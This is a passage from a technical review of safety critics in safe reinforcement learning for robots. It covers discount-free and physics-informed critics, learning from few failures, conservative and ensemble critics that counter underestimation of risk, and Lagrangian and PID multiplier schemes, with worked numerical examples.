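Even if all four held, the theorem would limit only the discounted score. Suppose a robot has a 1% chance of falling at every step. With a discount of 0.7, a perfect critic gives it a score of

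$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.01}{1 - 0.7 \times 0.99} \approx 0.023$$

which is well below the threshold of 0.1. Yet the robot would survive a 500-step Minitaur episode less than 1% of the time. The fall rate of 5% is thus an experimental result that the theorem does not explain.

### Training without a discount

Removing the discount creates a different problem. If a robot stands still and can never fall, its risk with $\gamma = 0.9$ must satisfy $Q = 0.9\,Q$, so $Q$ must be 0. With $\gamma = 1$, the equation becomes $Q = Q$, which any number satisfies, so the training data no longer determine the risk.

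In mathematical terms, the discounted update is a *contraction*: applied to any two guesses, it brings them closer together, so repeated updates lead to a single solution. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, study what happens without this property. Their critic outputs 1 if failure is unavoidable after an action and 0 if the robot can still avoid it forever:

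$$b(s,a) = i(s) + (1 - i(s)) \min_{a'} b(s',a')$$

Here $i(s)$ is 1 in a failure state and 0 elsewhere. Because of the minimum, the critic predicts failure under the safest possible behaviour from the next step on.

This equation has many solutions, including a useless one that labels every action unsafe. Castellano and colleagues prove that every other solution identifies a region in which the robot can stay forever without failing. The robot cannot enter this region from outside, so the region includes every state from which the robot could reach it.

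To stop training from settling on the useless solution, they add examples known to be safe, such as states near the robot's balance point. They also replace the squared error with *cross-entropy*, a loss for yes-or-no labels that heavily penalises confident mistakes. The program recomputes the labels and retrains the critic until its predictions agree with the equation across the whole dataset.

In tests on a simulated pendulum that must not fall past the horizontal, the method failed less often during training than an earlier safety critic with a discount of 0.9999, and its final policy was almost perfectly safe. The earlier critic was equally safe only with strict thresholds, which left fewer actions to explore.

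The theory covers only deterministic motion, and the binary label works poorly for noisy robots because it counts an action as unsafe if there is any chance of failure afterwards. On the ledge, every action carries some chance of failure, so the correct critic would label every action unsafe.

### Using the equations of motion

With a fixed time horizon, a critic can learn a probability without a discount. *Physics-informed RL for Maximal Safety Probability Estimation* (Hoshino and Nakahira, 2024) adds the remaining time to the robot's state. The robot receives a reward of 1 if it is still safe when the time runs out and 0 otherwise, so its expected return is the survival probability. This removes the ambiguity because the remaining time falls with every step, and the survival probability is known when it reaches zero.

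However, the critic now has to learn a value for every state at every remaining time, and the only reward comes at the end. Hoshino and Nakahira supply extra information from the equations of motion. For a robot with one state variable $x$, the survival probability $S$ over the next $\tau$ seconds satisfies

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial \tau} = f(x)\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial x} + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\frac{\partial^2 S}{\partial x^2}$$

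where $f$ is the average speed at which the state changes and $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise. The first term on the right describes how motion carries the robot towards safer or more dangerous states. The second describes how noise blends the survival probabilities of neighbouring states. $S$ is 0 at the boundary of failure and 1 when no time remains.

The training loss combines the usual error on recorded transitions, the mismatch between the two sides of this equation at randomly chosen points, and the error at the boundaries. The equation also applies at points the robot has never visited, so the critic can learn about dangerous states without the robot entering them.

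In *A Generalizable Physics-informed Learning Framework for Risk Probability Estimation*, Wang and Nakahira (2023) tested this on a simple simulated system, a point drifting along a line with random noise. They estimated the point's chance of returning to a safe region, training on data from one part of the line and testing on all of it. The average error was 0.003, compared with 0.092 for a smooth curve fitted to the same data. They also prove that an ordinary network can match the data in one region and be arbitrarily wrong elsewhere, and that adding the equation to training keeps the error in proportion to the training loss.

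In a two-dimensional example, Hoshino and Nakahira found that a standard learning algorithm often failed to find a safe policy from the final reward alone, and that adding the equation fixed this. The critic could also estimate survival over 2 time units from episodes lasting only 1 or 1.5, which reduced failures during training.

Training on the equation can also produce a wrong critic. A constant function satisfies the equation exactly because its derivatives are all zero, so only the boundary conditions rule it out. Hoshino and Nakahira (2026), in *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis*, found that training mainly on the equation can produce a nearly constant, wrong answer. They therefore start with ordinary updates from recorded transitions and phase in the equation later. This worked on a simulated drifting car with eight state variables, including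 the remaining time, and the learned values agreed with the outcomes of simulated runs.

All these methods need to know $f$ and $\sigma$, which are harder to model for a walking robot because it has many more state variables and its motion changes abruptly whenever a foot hits the ground. Ju and colleagues tested a version of their critic that used a simulator's standard dynamics to predict a quadruped's next state. On rough ground with strong pushes, errors in the model sometimes led this critic to put the chance of staying safe at about 0.5 when the state the robot actually reached scored close to 1, which caused unnecessary corrections. A critic that learned the effects of actions from data coped better with pushes, but the model-based version did better under frequent action noise.

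### Making the most of few failures

The failures in the training data can come from a simulator, which can produce thousands of falls without damaging a robot but only approximates real physics. They can also come from logs of earlier robots or vehicles, which reflect real physics but contain only the failures of the policy that produced them. Recovery RL trains its critic on such offline data first. A person can also supervise the robot and step in before it does damage, but demonstrations collected this way are mostly successes.

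A critic needs to train on failed attempts as well as successful ones. *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff* (2026) describes critics that judge a robot's progress from images. When their training data contained only successful attempts, their accuracy at telling successes from failures dropped by 26%. These critics score task progress, not danger, but a safety critic needs failures even more because it predicts them.

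*SAC-Loco* (2025) can extract about 150 labelled examples from a single fall of a simulated quadruped. The program stores the states from the 150 steps before the fall and trains a recovery policy that starts from them. It then restarts the simulator in each stored state, runs the recovery policy and records whether the robot regains its balance. The examples can include recoveries from states close to a fall. The critic learns which states the recovery policy can handle, so its estimates apply only if the robot can switch to that policy.

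*Arrive and Survive* (Li, Duan et al., 2026) trains a network using only the flag that marks a failure. For each recorded action, the program draws a random number of steps from a geometric distribution and checks whether the robot was still safe after that many steps. It trains the network on these yes-or-no labels with cross-entropy. The network's output estimates one minus the discounted failure probability, up to a factor of $\gamma$. Early actions are labeled directly, so information about a failure doesn't have to move back one step per training round.

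Li and colleagues developed this estimate for robots that learn to reach goals from their own recorded runs. Early in training, the buffer fills with short runs that end in failure. The standard method learns from the positions the robot reached before failing but doesn't account for how soon it failed, so it reinforces reckless behaviour. Li and colleagues give each run a weight of $1 - \gamma^L$, where $L$ is the number of steps before failure. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a run that fails after 10 steps has a weight of 0.10, and one that lasts 200 steps has a weight of 0.87. On twelve simulated navigation and walking tasks, their method improved survival, and robots trained with it spent at least as much time at the goal as those trained with the standard method.

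The treatment of timeouts makes the estimate somewhat optimistic. If the random number of steps extends beyond the time limit, the program counts the robot as having survived. For an action taken 100 steps before the limit, this happens in 37% of draws.

Ju and colleagues also label states directly, by whether the robot failed within a fixed number of steps. A window of 25 steps, or half a second, worked best. With 50 steps, the critic became harder to train and too cautious on unfamiliar ground. To keep failures in the training data as the policy improves, they store safe and unsafe examples in separate buffers and draw 80% of every batch from the unsafe one.

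This fixed share keeps rare failures in the training data, but it means the critic's output no longer matches the true probability of failure. If only 1% of states lead to failure in practice but 80% do in the training batches, a standard classifier will assign a risk of about 80% to a state whose true risk is 1%. Ju and colleagues reduce the effect by giving less weight to failures further ahead. Even so, the output is safer to use for ranking states than as a probability, unless it is corrected for the altered proportions.

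They compared their critic with SafeFall, a fall predictor for humanoid robots that labels only the beginning and the very end of each run. On flat ground with strong pushes, their critic detected failures 30 steps ahead on average, compared with 12 for SafeFall. It missed 8% of failures, while SafeFall missed 17%, but it raised more false alarms. They also report that both predictors classified only about 60% of episodes correctly, which is hard to reconcile with such low error rates. On uneven ground, which the critic had not seen in training, it missed 18% of failures, up from 8% on flat ground.

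## Keeping the critic from underestimating danger

A safety critic that has learned from few failures will rate some actions as riskier than they are and others as safer. These errors don't average out, because training shifts the policy towards actions with a high predicted return and a low predicted risk, including dangerous ones whose risk the critic underestimates.

### How training finds the critic's mistakes

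Suppose a robot can choose among ten actions that each carry a 5% risk of failure. The critic's estimates have independent errors that average zero, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The mean of the ten estimates is about right, but the lowest of them is only 1.9% on average. A robot that always takes the action with the lowest estimate will therefore fail about two and a half times as often as its critic predicts. In general, for errors $\varepsilon_a$ with a mean of zero,

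$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_a \,(Q(a) + \varepsilon_a)\big] \le \min_a Q(a)$$

Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, identify this underestimation as a key reason why constrained methods break their limits during training. When they compared the critics of two standard constrained algorithms with the average cost over 1,000 fresh episodes, both critics consistently underestimated the cost. The error also spreads, because the low estimate becomes part of the target for the action before it. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found severe underestimation in soft actor-critic with a Lagrange multiplier. They expect the problem to be worse for methods that use a replay buffer, because old data match the current policy poorly, which makes the errors larger.

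Return critics err upwards, whereas critics that predict failure err downwards, so soft actor-critic uses the lower of two return predictions. A critic that predicts survival, like EigenSafe's, also errs upwards. Wu and colleagues point out that a return critic can be far off and still be useful if it ranks the actions correctly. But the program compares a safety critic's output with a fixed limit. If the limit is 0.05, the true risk is 0.06 and the estimate is 0.04, the Lagrange multiplier falls when it should rise.

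Without intervention, when the critic underestimates an action's probability of failure, the robot takes the action, and the resulting failures raise the estimate. Overestimates may persist, because the robot avoids those actions and may never collect the data that would show they are safe.

### Randomness and missing data

A critic's prediction can be uncertain because the world is random or because the critic lacks data. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of learned models of a robot's environment, uses the standard terms *aleatoric uncertainty* for the first kind, which more data cannot remove, and *epistemic uncertainty* for the second.

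On the ledge from the earlier sections, a robot at the edge has a 0.1 probability of falling at the next step. This randomness is aleatoric uncertainty, which more data cannot reduce. But if the buffer holds only five visits to the edge, there is a 59% chance that none led directly to a fall, and the critic may then rate the edge as safe. After 1,000 visits, the observed fall rate will usually be within a percentage point of the true one.

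The survey recommends gathering information or restricting operation when uncertainty comes from limited knowledge, and robust control when it comes from randomness that will remain. A designer therefore needs to know which kind of uncertainty a critic measures. The variance network in WCSAC estimates aleatoric uncertainty, which is how much the cost varies from run to run, so it does not indicate when the robot has entered a state unlike any in its data.

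The division also depends on the sensors. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) observes that a quantity missing from the model's inputs behaves like irreducible noise, even if someone could measure it. Slips look random to a robot that cannot detect wet patches on a floor, no matter how often it crosses the room. A camera that shows the patches would make many of the slips predictable.

### Conservative Safety Critics

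Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2021, deliberately train the critic to overestimate risk. They adapted conservative Q-learning, a method for learning from a fixed dataset that lowers the predicted return of unfamiliar actions. With the sign reversed, it raises their predicted risk:

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\pi}\,[Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a)]\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[(Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) - y)^2\big]$$

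Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the replay buffer, $y$ is the usual target and $\alpha$ is a weight. The last term is the ordinary squared error. The bracketed term lowers the estimates for recorded actions and raises them for actions the current policy would choose in the same states. If the policy chooses actions exactly as often as they occur in the buffer, the two effects cancel.

For a critic that stores a separate number for each action, setting the derivative to zero gives the size of the correction:

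$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) = y + \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathcal{D}}(a \mid s)} - 1\right)$$

where $\pi_{\mathcal{D}}$ is the frequency of each action in the buffer. Suppose the robot took a cautious step in 80% of its recorded visits to a state and a bold one in 20%, and the policy now chooses each half the time. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the estimate for the bold step rises by 0.075 and the one for the cautious step falls by 0.019. Averaged over the policy's choices, the critic overestimates risk by 0.028. It still underestimates the action that the policy has been moving away from, which matters when a filter judges actions one at a time.

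In the formula, the correction is proportional to $\alpha$, but Bharadhwaj and colleagues found nearly the same performance with $\alpha$ set to 0.05, 0.5 and 5. They used 0.5 and capped the critic's output at 1.

They also limit how far each update may move the policy, because a critic trained on one policy's failures gives little information about a very different policy. They measure this change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical probability distributions and grows as they differ, and keep its average over states at or below $\delta = 0.01$. For a policy that draws one command from a normal distribution of fixed width, this allows the mean to move by up to about 0.14 standard deviations. The program shrinks a step that is too large, and abandons the update if the step is still too large after 20 attempts.

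During exploration, the program draws up to 100 actions from the policy and takes the one with the lowest predicted risk, even if that risk is above the desired threshold $\epsilon$. This selection can also favor actions whose risk the critic underestimates. If 100 actions each had a true risk of 5% and the critic made the same independent errors as before, the lowest estimate would be about zero. In a real network, the errors for similar actions are correlated, so the effect will be smaller.

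The threshold changes from one round of training to the next:

$$\epsilon = (1-\gamma)\,(\chi - \hat{V})$$

where $\chi$ is the failure limit per episode and $\hat{V}$ is the average number of failures per episode in the previous round. The second factor is the unused part of the failure budget. The first divides it among the roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps that a discounted score covers, which is 100 steps for $\gamma = 0.99$.

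With a limit of 0.03 and no recent failures, the threshold is 0.0003. After a round with a failure rate of 0.02, it is 0.0001. If the rate is above 0.03, the threshold is negative and no valid probability can be low enough to pass, so the robot takes the lowest-scoring of its 100 draws at every step.

Even the loosest setting is stricter than the limit, which allows a 3% chance of failure. A robot with a constant risk per step scores 0.0003 only if that risk is about 3 in a million, which gives a 0.15% chance of failure over a 500-step episode.

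### What the failure bound says

Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove an upper bound on the failure probability after each policy update, which holds with high probability:

$$V_{\text{new}} \le \chi + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_C\,\sqrt{2\delta}}{(1-\gamma)^2} - \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma} + \zeta$$

- $\chi$ is the failure limit.
- $\zeta$ is the error in the measured failure rate. It can be substantial in small samples: a policy that fails in 3% of episodes has a 22% chance of getting through 50 episodes without a failure.
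- $\Delta$ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates the *safety advantage* of the new policy's actions. This advantage is the risk of an action minus the old policy's average risk in the same state.
- $\epsilon_C$ is the size of the new policy's expected safety advantage in the state where it is largest. Together with $\delta$, it limits how much harm a change of policy can do.

Suppose the new policy's actions add at most one percentage point of risk in any state, so $\epsilon_C = 0.01$. With a discount of 0.99 and a divergence limit of 0.01, the policy-change term is

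$$\frac{\sqrt{0.02} \times 0.99 \times 0.01}{0.0001} \approx 14$$

A probability cannot exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative unless the overestimation term cancels nearly all of this. The bound would fall back to $\chi$ only if $\Delta$ exceeded 0.14. The new policy's average action would then have a predicted risk of at least 0.13, more than 400 times the loosest threshold, and the filter would reject almost every action.

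The conditions in the proof are even harder to meet. Nobody can calculate $\epsilon_C$ before the update, so Bharadhwaj and colleagues use 2, the only value they can guarantee. The policy-change term is then about 2,800, and the critic would have to overestimate the advantage by more than 28, although its output is capped at 1. They acknowledge that a large overestimate would leave the robot with no acceptable action, so they stop after 100 draws. They concede that the guarantee therefore fails early in training.

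Smaller updates don't make the bound practical. Without any overestimation, reducing the policy-change term to 0.01 would require a $\delta$ of about $5 \times 10^{-9}$, and each update could move the mean command by only a ten-thousandth of a standard deviation. Lowering the discount factor to 0.9 reduces the term from 14 to 0.13, but the critic then gives little weight to failures more than a few dozen steps away. The inequality behind the proof applies to discounted costs, so even at 0.99, a fall at the end of a 500-step episode counts for less than 1% as much as an immediate one.

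A further theorem states that total failures grow only with the square root of the number of training steps if the designer tightens the limit over time. Four times as much training would then cause about twice as many failures. The proof also requires the overestimation to outweigh the policy-change term. The constant multiplying the square root grows with the number of states and actions, which is infinite for a robot with continuous joint angles.

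### Fewer failures in simulation

The experiments are more encouraging than the bound. Bharadhwaj and colleagues used five simulated tasks, with four random seeds each:

- A point and a car each cross a maze with traps, and fail if they spend too long inside them.
- A robot arm pushes an upright block without toppling it.
- The same arm pushes a block without letting it leave a marked area.
- A four-legged Laikago robot, which can already stand, learns to walk without falling.

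The conservative critic reduced the failure rate during training by up to 50% compared with earlier methods, while earning similar or higher rewards. The paper gives the failure limit as 0.03 in the main results and 0.05 in the appendix. The failure rate of a version of Leave no Trace with 20 critics also fell almost to zero, but much later. In the car task, starting every method with 1,000 transitions labelled safe or unsafe reduced failures further, and the conservative critic benefited most.

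Failures still occurred with the limit set to 0, mostly early in training. They attribute these to errors in a critic trained on little data. The failure rate dropped below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes, which is quick for a simulator but more than the 400 or so that the physical Minitaur needed to learn to walk. The task descriptions mention no added motor or sensor noise, so the results don't show how the method performs with either.

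### Several critics instead of one

Another remedy is to train two critics and use the higher estimate. In the ten-action example, two critics with independent errors would raise the estimate for the chosen action from 1.9% to 3.7%, and four would raise it to about 5%, the true value. Critics that share training data also share some errors, so the real benefit is smaller. When Gao and colleagues took the higher of two estimates in two simulated navigation tasks, the underestimation shrank but did not disappear. They attribute the remaining underestimation to correlation between the networks. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the highest of four critics' estimates and calls this a heuristic.

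Wu and colleagues use the whole *ensemble*, a set of critics with the same design and data but different random starting weights. They estimate risk as the mean prediction plus $k$ standard deviations. If five critics predict 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.11, the mean is 0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.032. With $k = 0.5$ the estimate is 0.066, and with $k = 2$ it is 0.113.

In their tests, this removed most of the underestimation and kept costs closer to the limit. It can also lower the return, because the program rejects some safe policies. Wu and colleagues therefore add a penalty that steadies the policy near a good solution. The robot then collects more data in that region, the critics' estimates converge, and the safety margin shrinks. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) uses the same kind of upper bound for policies that learn from a fixed dataset, even though this narrows the choice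 of policies.

COX-Q, introduced in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026), measures both kinds of uncertainty. Each critic predicts a range of quantiles of the future cost, and their spread reflects randomness. Disagreement between critics about the same quantile reflects missing data. To counter underestimation, COX-Q pools the quantiles from all the critics and discards the lowest ones before computing the training target. The way it controls costs during exploration relies on accurate critics, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that this control is not effective early in training.

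All these methods rely on critics disagreeing where they lack data, which doesn't always happen. *Nothing to Disagree About* cites a finding that when learned models predict many steps ahead, their predictions can drift away from what the robot would really experience and towards familiar situations, where the models agree. The models then disagree less as their predictions get worse.

Disagreement can also rise where there is little danger. The false alarms in Ju and colleagues' simulated quadruped experiments coincided with spikes in ensemble disagreement. *Towards Safe World Models* warns that a score that rises in every unusual scene can trigger too many interventions. It recommends comparing the score in harmless unfamiliar states with the score just before a violation.

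### Extra cost near danger

Adding the same safety margin everywhere works poorly compared with identifying which situations are dangerous. Gao and colleagues tried adding a constant of 3, 5 or 15 to the cost estimate. All three reduced the return, and the policy broke the limit more often with 5 than with 3.

The MICE method stores unsafe states from the latest round of training and adds a cost when the robot comes near one. It compares the current state with the ten nearest stored states. An identical state counts as 1, and one at a distance of 0.1 counts as only 0.09, so the added cost is concentrated around known dangers. MICE reduces the weight of the added cost when the critic's estimate exceeds the cost measured in new runs, and increases it when the estimate is too low.

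Gao and colleagues tested MICE with six random seeds on four navigation tasks and four simulated running robots with speed limits. The critic's bias approached zero, and MICE broke the cost limit much less than earlier methods while earning similar returns. On the running robots, it stayed within the cost limit throughout training. The theory is weaker than these results because its bound on violations has the same policy-change term as the bound for Conservative Safety Critics, and Gao and colleagues used the same discount and divergence limit.

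For a physical robot, the memory has two drawbacks. It contains only dangers the robot has already encountered, unless someone adds examples from older data. It also depends on accurate labels for unsafe states, which the simulator provided, but Gao and colleagues warn that real cost signals may be noisy. They suggest storing a state only when its expected future cost is high, so that one false reading has less influence.

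*Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) extends the penalty to unfamiliar actions as well as known unsafe ones. It trains the critic on a fixed dataset and requires the critic's average estimate of danger for both groups to stay above a chosen level. This protects a robot from dangers missing from its data, but it also marks harmless new actions as dangerous, and a robot that learns only from that dataset cannot correct the error.

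### Treating ignorance as a separate warning

A program can check the risk estimate and its uncertainty separately instead of adding them together. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) does this with an *evidential critic*, a single network that outputs both a risk estimate and a measure of how much evidence supports it. The loss penalises high evidence values for estimates that are far from their targets. If either the risk or the uncertainty is too high, a recovery policy trained on human demonstrations takes over.

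They compared it with three other critics on a robot arm that plugs in a USB connector. The first is trained with SQRL's objective and gives a single estimate. The second uses dropout, which runs one network several times with random parts switched off and measures how much the answers vary. The third is an ensemble. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of two shares, the safe runs and the unsafe runs that the critic classifies correctly, so guessing scores 0.5. The changed conditions included distracting objects and different cable layouts.

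| Critic | Balanced accuracy, familiar conditions | Balanced accuracy, changed conditions | Calibration error, familiar / changed | Time per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single estimate | 0.70 | 0.58 | not reported | 2.4 ms |
| Dropout | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.29 / 0.13 | 4.2 ms |
| Ensemble | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.38 / 0.30 | 8.2 ms |
| Evidential | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.07 / 0.09 | 2.6 ms |

The ensemble classified runs better than the single estimate, but it was poorly calibrated. Shithil and Liu also object that it is slow, but speed matters less here because the arm has 100 milliseconds to choose each action.

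They then trained the arm for three sessions of three hours with each learning method. Training with the evidential critic produced 15 unsafe events per session, compared with 35 when the single estimate was used with the same recovery policy. When they used only the evidential critic's risk estimate, without the uncertainty check, the count was 32. Most of the improvement therefore came from handing over control when the critic lacked evidence. In two simulated tasks, the full method reduced unsafe events by 30% and 13% compared with the single estimate, but without the uncertainty check it did no better.

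This is the most direct evidence that measuring a critic's ignorance prevents failures on a real robot, though it comes from one physical task and three sessions per method. Shithil and Liu did not train the arm with an ensemble deciding when to intervene, so the lower failure count doesn't show that evidential critics prevent more failures than ensembles. Neither they nor Gao and colleagues tested the loss from Conservative Safety Critics, so how it compares with the newer methods is unknown.

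In the changed conditions, the evidential critic recognised only 57% of the unsafe USB runs, and 15 events in three hours is still one every 12 minutes.

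## Putting the risk estimate into the policy update

Most methods add the safety critic's predicted risk, multiplied by a weight, to the actor's objective. They differ mainly in how they set that weight, which affects how often the robot fails during and after training.

### One update, step by step

With soft actor-critic and a Lagrange multiplier, one round of training goes as follows:

1. The program draws a batch of states from the replay buffer.
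2. The policy proposes an action for each state. Its network outputs a mean $\mu(s)$ and a spread $\sigma(s)$, and the program computes $a = \mu(s) + \sigma(s)\,\xi$, where $\xi$ is random noise.
3. The return critic predicts the return of each action, and the safety critic predicts its risk.
4. The program combines both predictions in one loss and adjusts the policy's weights to reduce it.
5. It compares the average predicted risk with the limit and adjusts the multiplier.

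The loss in step 4 is

$$L_\pi = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) - Q(s,a) + \lambda\,(Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) - \epsilon)\,\big]$$

where $\epsilon$ is the limit on risk, $\lambda$ is the multiplier and the first term is the entropy bonus. SQRL's actor follows the same objective. The noise $\xi$ doesn't depend on the network, so the program can calculate how a small change in the weights would change the action, and how that would change each critic's prediction. Suppose a step 1 cm longer would raise the predicted return by 0.02 and the predicted risk by 0.004. Leaving the entropy bonus aside, the update lengthens the step if $\lambda$ is below 5 and shortens it if $\lambda$ is above 5.

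Step 5 then changes the multiplier:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \big[\,\lambda + \eta\,(\bar{q} - \epsilon)\,\big]_+$$

Here $\bar{q}$ is the average predicted risk, $\eta$ is a learning rate, and the plus sign means negative results become 0. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned penalty for violating the constraint. The average covers stored states, including some that only earlier policies visited, so it can differ from the average risk on the robot's next run.

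### A fast action and a careful one

Suppose a robot can cross a room in two ways. The fast way earns a reward of 1.0 with a 0.08 risk of a fall, while the careful way earns 0.7 with a 0.01 risk. The limit on average risk is 0.03.

If the robot chooses the fast way with probability $p$, its average risk is $0.01 + 0.07p$. This reaches 0.03 at $p = 2/7$, so the best policy within the limit goes fast about 29% of the time and earns 0.786 on average. The policy has no reason to move away from this mixture only if both actions score equally after the penalty:

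$$1.0 - 0.08\,\lambda = 0.7 - 0.01\,\lambda$$

The solution is $\lambda \approx 4.29$. The policy always goes fast under a fixed penalty below this value and always goes carefully under one above it. At exactly this value, every mixture scores the same, so the penalty alone doesn't select 29%. Chen and colleagues note more generally that a fixed weight may not reproduce the constrained problem's solution. A learned multiplier can produce the mixture because it keeps adjusting until the average risk matches the limit.

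The entropy bonus changes these figures. With a temperature of 0.1, the policy goes fast half the time at $\lambda = 4.29$, which gives an average risk of 0.045. The multiplier must rise to about 5.6 to bring the average risk down to 0.03. If the operator then has the robot always take the more probable action after training, it always crosses carefully and its failure rate drops to 1%, although the learned policy is the same.

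In 1,000 crossings, the mixed policy goes fast about 286 times and falls about 30 times, with about 23 of those falls on fast crossings. The average limit is suitable if the owner mainly cares about the repair bill, but it is a poor fit if a person is standing next to the robot, because each fast crossing has an 8% risk of a fall.

Limiting each action's estimated failure probability to 0.03 rules out the fast crossing. The robot then falls in about 1% of crossings, and its average reward drops by 11%, to 0.7. However, this limit depends entirely on the critic's estimate for each action. If the critic estimates the fast crossing's risk at 0.02, the robot may go fast every time and fall in 8% of crossings. A multiplier adjusted using the same critic has the same problem, but one adjusted using counted falls would eventually correct the error.

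### Why the multiplier lags and overshoots

The multiplier changes only after the policy has violated the limit, and it keeps rising until the violation stops. In the example, suppose the learning rate is 1 and $\lambda$ starts at 0. The policy soon goes fast every time, so its average risk exceeds the limit by 0.05, and $\lambda$ takes 86 updates to reach 4.29. The policy then takes some time to change, and $\lambda$ keeps rising until it does.

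If $\lambda$ has reached 6.3 by the time the robot always crosses carefully, it then falls by only 0.02 per update. The robot stays needlessly careful for about 100 updates before the cycle can start again. $\lambda$ falls more slowly than it rises because slack can never exceed the limit, while a violation can be much larger.

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) explains this with control theory. The usual multiplier is a running sum of past violations, which engineers call integral control. This sum peaks as the violation returns to zero, a quarter of a cycle after the violation peaked. Convergence proofs for the method require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy, so training can produce many unsafe policies before it converges.

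Their remedy is a PID controller, a standard device in engineering that adds two further terms to the running sum:

$$\lambda = \big[\,K_P\,\Delta + K_I\,I + K_D\,\partial\,\big]_+$$

- $\Delta$ is the current violation, the measured cost minus the limit.
- $I$ is the running sum of violations, which the program keeps from going below zero.
- $\partial$ is the increase in cost since the last update, or 0 if the cost fell.
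- $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$ are weights that the designer chooses.

In the crossing example, with $K_I = 1$ and $K_P = 50$, the proportional term adds 2.5 to the multiplier as soon as the robot always goes fast, so the sum needs only 36 updates to supply the rest. Once the robot always crosses carefully, the same term immediately subtracts 1.0. The derivative term responds to a rising cost, so it can act before the cost exceeds the limit.

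Stooke and colleagues tested the controller in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots cross an arena and incur a cost for touching hazards. The plain multiplier oscillated or overshot in most tasks. In a button-pressing task with a 12-jointed, four-legged robot, adding the proportional term damped the oscillations at every cost limit they tried, and the derivative term removed the overshoot. A much higher $K_I$ also suppressed the oscillations, but the multiplier then jumped between extremes and the final return fell.

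Two further changes made training steadier. The first divides the whole objective by $1 + \lambda$, because a large multiplier would otherwise make the policy's steps too large. The second rescales the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient, because multiplying all rewards by ten would otherwise require a multiplier ten times as large. With this rescaling, training was almost identical when rewards were scaled by 0.1, 1 and 10.

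*Saute RL* (2022), however, reports no significant difference between PID control and a plain multiplier, even after considerable tuning. In its Car Goal task, PID had a lower mean cost (13.7 vs. 16.7) but a higher 99th percentile (83 vs. 64), so a lower mean doesn't guarantee fewer very bad episodes.

*Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian* (2021) applies a similar controller to the probability of staying safe. Its plain multiplier oscillated when the required probability was 90%. When training started from an unsafe policy, the running sum grew so quickly that the policy became 100% safe, which was stricter than required, so the method limits the sum when the violation is large.

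*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) estimates the disturbances that raise or lower the cost, so that the multiplier can compensate for them. Its formula includes the plain and PID multipliers as special cases. Its results so far come only from simulation.

On a physical robot, all these controllers need a reliable measurement of the failure rate. If the true rate is 3%, a count over 100 runs has a standard error of 1.7 percentage points, so a derivative term would mostly respond to random variation. Stooke and colleagues smooth the measurements, but this brings back some of the delay. The critic's estimate is available after every update and varies less, but it tends to be too low.

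### A separate multiplier for each state

A single multiplier also averages risk across places. Suppose a robot spends four-fifths of its time on open floor, with a risk of 0.01 per decision, and the rest near a staircase. A limit of 0.03 on the average risk then permits a risk of 0.11 near the stairs.

A multiplier network takes the state as input and outputs a penalty weight for it, so the penalty can be high near the stairs and low elsewhere. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* that these networks oscillate more than a single weight used for every state. Raising the weight for one dangerous state also raises it for safe states nearby. When the policy stops visiting a dangerous state, later training can erase the penalty there, even though the danger remains.

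Their method, ALaM, makes two changes. It adds a quadratic penalty to the policy's loss, so that the penalty in each state is

$$\lambda(s)\,F(s) + \frac{\rho}{2}\,F(s)^2$$

while the constraint is active. Here $F(s)$ is the predicted cost above the limit, and $\rho$ sets the strength of the extra term. The slope of this penalty with respect to $F(s)$ is $\lambda(s) + \rho F(s)$, so the effective weight rises as soon as the predicted cost does. The program then trains the multiplier network to output that same value, or 0 if it is negative, by ordinary regression. The policy update therefore already uses the weight that the multiplier network has yet to learn.

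Stooke and colleagues pointed out that a quadratic penalty damps oscillations in much the same way as their proportional term. The penalty adds little computation. In *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026), soft actor-critic took 10.1 seconds per measured stretch of training with the penalty and 10.5 without it. The penalty also steadied the multiplier in that paper's own method.

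Zhang and colleagues tested ALaM with soft actor-critic on eight simulated tasks, with five random seeds each. A single multiplier and an ordinary multiplier network both oscillated strongly. PID control reduced the oscillation but often lowered the return. ALaM had the best overall combination of return and cost. Around obstacles, its multipliers rose with the robot's speed, which makes sense because a faster robot needs more distance to brake.

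The proof that ALaM converges relies on three assumptions that don't hold for a walking robot: motion is deterministic, the networks can represent any function exactly, and the return and cost are simple bowl-shaped functions of the policy.

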